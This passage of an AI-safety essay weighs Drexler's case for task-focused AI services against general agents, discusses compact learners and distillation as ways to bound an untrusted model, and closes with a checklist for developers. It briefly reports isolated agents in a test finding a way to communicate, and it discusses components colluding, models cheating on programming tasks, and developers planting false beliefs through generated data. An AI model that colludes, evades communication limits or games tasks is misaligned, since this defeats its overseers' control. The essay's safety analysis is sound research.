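A compact learner could keep the first two freedoms and still have only audited knowledge. Those freedoms may be worth a lot. In Gwern's example from queueing theory, customers who can pick the better of two queues get almost all the benefit of choosing among many. If learning works similarly, a small amount of choice might capture much of an agent's advantage. That advantage would also be smaller if models gain most of their ability by learning to predict fixed data. But on any task whose facts keep changing, a learner that can't look anything up will probably do worse than one that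 can.

*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason why a tool might recommend that it be allowed to act. Suppose someone asks an AI for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources and may be the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. This is a serious concern for a general planning system, but it hardly applies to a specialist that receives a temperature limit and a list of metals and can return only the shape of a heat sink.

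#### Drexler's case against agents

Drexler argues that agents "offer no compelling value". People want AI to drive cars, design spacecraft or prove theorems, and no single service needs every skill that AI could have. More generally, they need a way to produce new services. If AI development can supply that, he sees no strong military or economic reason to combine all the skills in one self-modifying agent. Separate systems also make it easier to compare rival designs and have one system check another's work for faults.

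He has two answers to the worry that humans are too slow. First, people can guide and monitor basic research without taking part in every step, because new algorithms don't affect the world until someone applies them. Second, many copies can share the advice that one of them receives. Suppose a service encounters 10,000 situations that each need five minutes of human advice the first time. A single user would spend 833 hours giving that advice, while 1,000 users sharing the work would spend 50 minutes each. But this saving depends on pooling experience, which weakens the rule that each copy should forget its tasks.

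Drexler also responds to the criticism that developing separate systems to cover a complete range of skills could be expensive. He argues that developers already build large systems by combining components, such as vision and planning in a self-driving car, so they would not have to start with one general system and work out how to divide it. This reply is weaker now that a single language model can provide many services.

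In 2017, the researcher Tobias Baumann wrote *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* about an earlier version of Drexler's report. In it, he calls himself "fairly sceptical" that people could keep control of high-level strategic decisions without becoming less competitive. He also thinks we should be much more uncertain about AI than Drexler's writing often implies. Baumann doesn't develop these objections in his brief notes, but Gwern's argument about speed is one possible reason for them.

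Drexler himself doubted that the lack of a strong economic reason to build agents would stop people from building them. He wrote that so many people want to build a general artificial agent that someone probably will unless others actively prevent it. He hoped that highly capable services would exist first and help to manage the danger.

Even if Drexler is right about agents, it doesn't follow that compact learners can compete. He compares separate services with a single agent, and developers can give those services as much knowledge as they like. A compact learner also has to compete with services that have equally narrow tasks but far more knowledge.

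### Drexler's change of emphasis

By 2019 Drexler was himself arguing for better-informed services. In Section 21 of his report, "Broad world knowledge can support safe task performance", he refers to the 2015 proposal and agrees that tight limits on knowledge could help restrict what a system can do. But he relies more on training a system for a single task, such as translation.

Drexler cites translation research at Google in which one network with 278 million parameters learned to translate 12 pairs of languages, with results reasonably close to those of the best single-pair models. The network represented sentences in different languages similarly when they had the same meaning. It had evidently learned something about meaning that was not specific to any one language, although it could still only translate.

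Drexler also gives a reason why knowledge could make a system safer. An AI trained on news, history, fiction and law could learn to predict what people would approve of, and other systems could use its predictions to reject bad plans. A compact learner would lack this common sense. If it designed a heat sink for a children's device, it wouldn't know that a hot metal edge might burn a hand unless someone had included that in the requirements. Limiting a system's knowledge may therefore protect people if it has harmful aims, but make accidents more likely if it doesn't.

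He warns that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that pursued profit without limits. The safety comes from the task, so it disappears if someone changes the task.

The 2019 report still lists limits on knowledge as a way to constrain an AI system. Its list of methods, adapted from the 2015 report, replaces intelligence distillation with "model distillation" and adds optimisation as a constraint. But the report as a whole relies much more on dividing up tasks and having systems check one another than on limiting what any of them knows.

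Drexler's 2023 review of the report, which skipped the section on compact learners, went further in the same direction. He wrote that language models had shown that broad knowledge was practical and easy to redirect to new tasks, and that methods for keeping them on task were flawed but gave bounded results. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and seemed likely to be developed. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a group of task-focused systems.

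In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective on 27 of his essays, Drexler doesn't mention compact learners either. He expects safety to come from organising AI systems much as people organise large projects. Several systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and specialised systems carry out limited tasks under supervision. He argues that developers then don't have to choose between limiting what AI can do and relying on its good intentions. Each component can be as capable as they can make it, because none has to be trustworthy by itself.

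If Drexler's approach works, developers have much less reason to use intelligence distillation. But it works only if the components can't collude, and Drexler relies on diverse systems, opposing roles and restricted communication to prevent that. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They were taking a test and had not been organised as critics of one another, so the incident is not a fair trial of his design, but it does show that restrictions on communication can fail. Limiting what the components know might then be a useful second safeguard, because components that know little about the world would have less to collude about.

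One idea in the essay is close to the compact learner. Drexler expects new methods to move knowledge out of a model's parameters and into separate stores that people can update, so a small model could draw on a large body of knowledge without containing it. He presents this mainly as a way to cut costs or improve performance, but it would also suit knowledge metering, since developers could give each specialist a different store. They would get some of the control that intelligence distillation is meant to provide without needing an untrusted AI to design the learner.

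### What later researchers took up

The 2015 report had readers outside FHI. A Polish periodical printed a translation, *MDL destylacja inteligencji*, in April 2021. Later researchers have mostly developed the broader idea of making a safer model from a capable one, and they seem to have reached it in several ways. For example, Ryan Greenblatt notes in a post for Redwood Research that *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* arrived independently at the idea of using distillation to control a model's capabilities.

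These researchers have generally stopped requiring the smallest possible learner. One likely reason is that in Greenblatt's version, the student keeps nearly all the teacher's ability, so a company could use it in place of the original without losing many customers. Researchers can also test his version on existing models, whereas Drexler's needs an AI that can design a general learner from scratch.

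Greenblatt's version could be worth trying even if it fails to remove misalignment. Developers could repeat the distillation several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, to see which part causes a particular behaviour. If the student model stops cheating when developers leave out the teacher's programming tasks, that is evidence that the cheating came from those tasks.

Distillation could also give developers more control over what a student model believes. If most of its knowledge comes from text the developers have generated, they can include false statements that look just like the true ones. Greenblatt thinks a very intelligent model might see through some of them. But it might still have to guess how competently its developers are managing AI and what precautions they have taken, which another model would know. A model that is unsure about the precautions would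 find it harder to plan around them.

Greenblatt's version works best when the base model is harmless and the misalignment appears during later reinforcement learning. He considers it reasonable to assume that a base model isn't coherently misaligned as long as it isn't much more powerful than those of 2025. If future models became misaligned while learning to predict text, developers would have to start with a weaker student and reproduce much more of the original training. This would reduce the compute advantage of distillation when they most needed a safe student.

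### A checklist for developers

For a developer who already has a capable AI that it doesn't trust, making a bounded system from it is likely to be worth the cost if these conditions hold:

1. **The developer can get honest work from the capable AI, or can detect dishonest work.** For intelligence distillation, this probably means using a version from before it showed signs of working against its developers. For ordinary distillation, the developer needs a student that starts out harmless and some way to tell whether the result has improved.
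2. **The bounded system will replace the capable AI in risky work.** If the company goes on using both for the same jobs, it has paid for a second system and kept the original danger.
3. **The job needs a small, stable body of knowledge.** Circuit design is a better candidate than translation or business strategy, because developers can list most of what a circuit designer has to know.
4. **People have time to check the results.** A mathematical proof can wait for a reviewer, but a decision about a cyberattack in progress may not be able to.
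5. **The developer can afford to fall behind.** It may have a lead over its competitors, customers who will pay for a safer system, or rules that impose similar costs on everyone.
6. **Simpler precautions are not enough.** If isolating the capable AI and checking its answers would make a job acceptably safe, building another system adds expense and a new opportunity for something to go wrong.
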